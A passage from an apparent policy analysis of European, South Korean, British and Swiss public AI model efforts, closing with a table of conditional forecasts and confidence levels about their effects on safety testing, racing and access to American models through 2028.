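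EUROPA's usefulness as a fallback will depend on computers as much as on the model. Domyn says in *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) that Europe can train a frontier model but would need massive new infrastructure to run one for hundreds of millions of people. The gigafactories might eventually provide some of it. The Associated Press reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) that the EU is offering €10 billion for them, but Stan reports that only about €1 billion is committed so far.

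The South Korean project is the most likely to prompt the kind of copycat subsidies that Jakubik and colleagues found. It has a large budget, a clear rival and a security purpose, since officials justify it partly by citing the cyber threats that Claude Mythos revealed.

Britain's influence will probably come from its AI Security Institute and not from the companies its Sovereign AI Unit supports.

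Each percentage below is a rough judgment of how likely a prediction is to come true if its condition holds. If the condition doesn't hold, the prediction is neither right nor wrong.

| Effort and question | Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI: care | If safety research is not one of its main programs, no leading company will change its testing because of EFAI | 85% | A leading company credits EFAI for a test or safeguard |
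| EFAI: racing | If its models are more than a year behind, no leading company will release a model sooner because of them | 95% | Company documents or staff link an earlier release to EFAI |
| EFAI: racing | If it publishes a method that cuts training costs tenfold, leading developers elsewhere will adopt it within a year | 85% | Outsiders confirm the saving, but no leading developer uses the method a year later |
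| EFAI: leverage | If it has no model within six months of the leaders, it will not win Europe earlier access to restricted American models | 85% | An American company or official credits EFAI for earlier access |
| EUROPA: care | If it publishes its weights, it will test less thoroughly for dangerous abilities than the leading companies do | 75% | Outside evaluators judge its tests at least as thorough |
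| EUROPA: racing | If it trains only on the prize allocation, it will not beat the best open-weight model available at its release | 95% | An independent index ranks it first among open-weight models |
| EUROPA: leverage | If nobody pays for enough computers to run it widely, no EU government will make it the main model for its ministries | 85% | A government does so |
| South Korea: care | If its terms set performance targets but require no outside safety tests, it will not delay a release for safety | 75% | The project announces such a delay |
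| South Korea: racing | If it starts on time, another government will cite it when funding a frontier model | 65% | No government has done so |
| South Korea: leverage | If its budget doesn't grow, its best model will stay more than six months behind the closed leaders, too far to replace them in cyberdefense | 85% | An independent index puts it within six months |
| Britain: care | If the AI Security Institute keeps its early access, companies will credit it with more safety changes than any public developer | 80% | Companies credit a public developer with more |
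| Britain: racing | If the Sovereign AI Unit only supports companies, no leading developer will speed up because of it | 95% | A leading developer links a faster schedule to a company the unit supports |
| Britain: leverage | If Washington again bars all foreigners from a model, British users will lose it too | 80% | Washington exempts Britain |
| Apertus: care | If it stays far behind the frontier, no leading company will match its openness about training data | 95% | A leading company publishes its full training data |
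| Apertus: racing | If its developers get less than ten times their original computing power, it will stay more than a year behind the leaders | 95% | An independent index puts it less than a year behind |
| Apertus: leverage | If Swiss agencies lose access to American models, they will rely more on stronger open-weight models than on Apertus | 70% | Apertus does most of their AI work during a cutoff |
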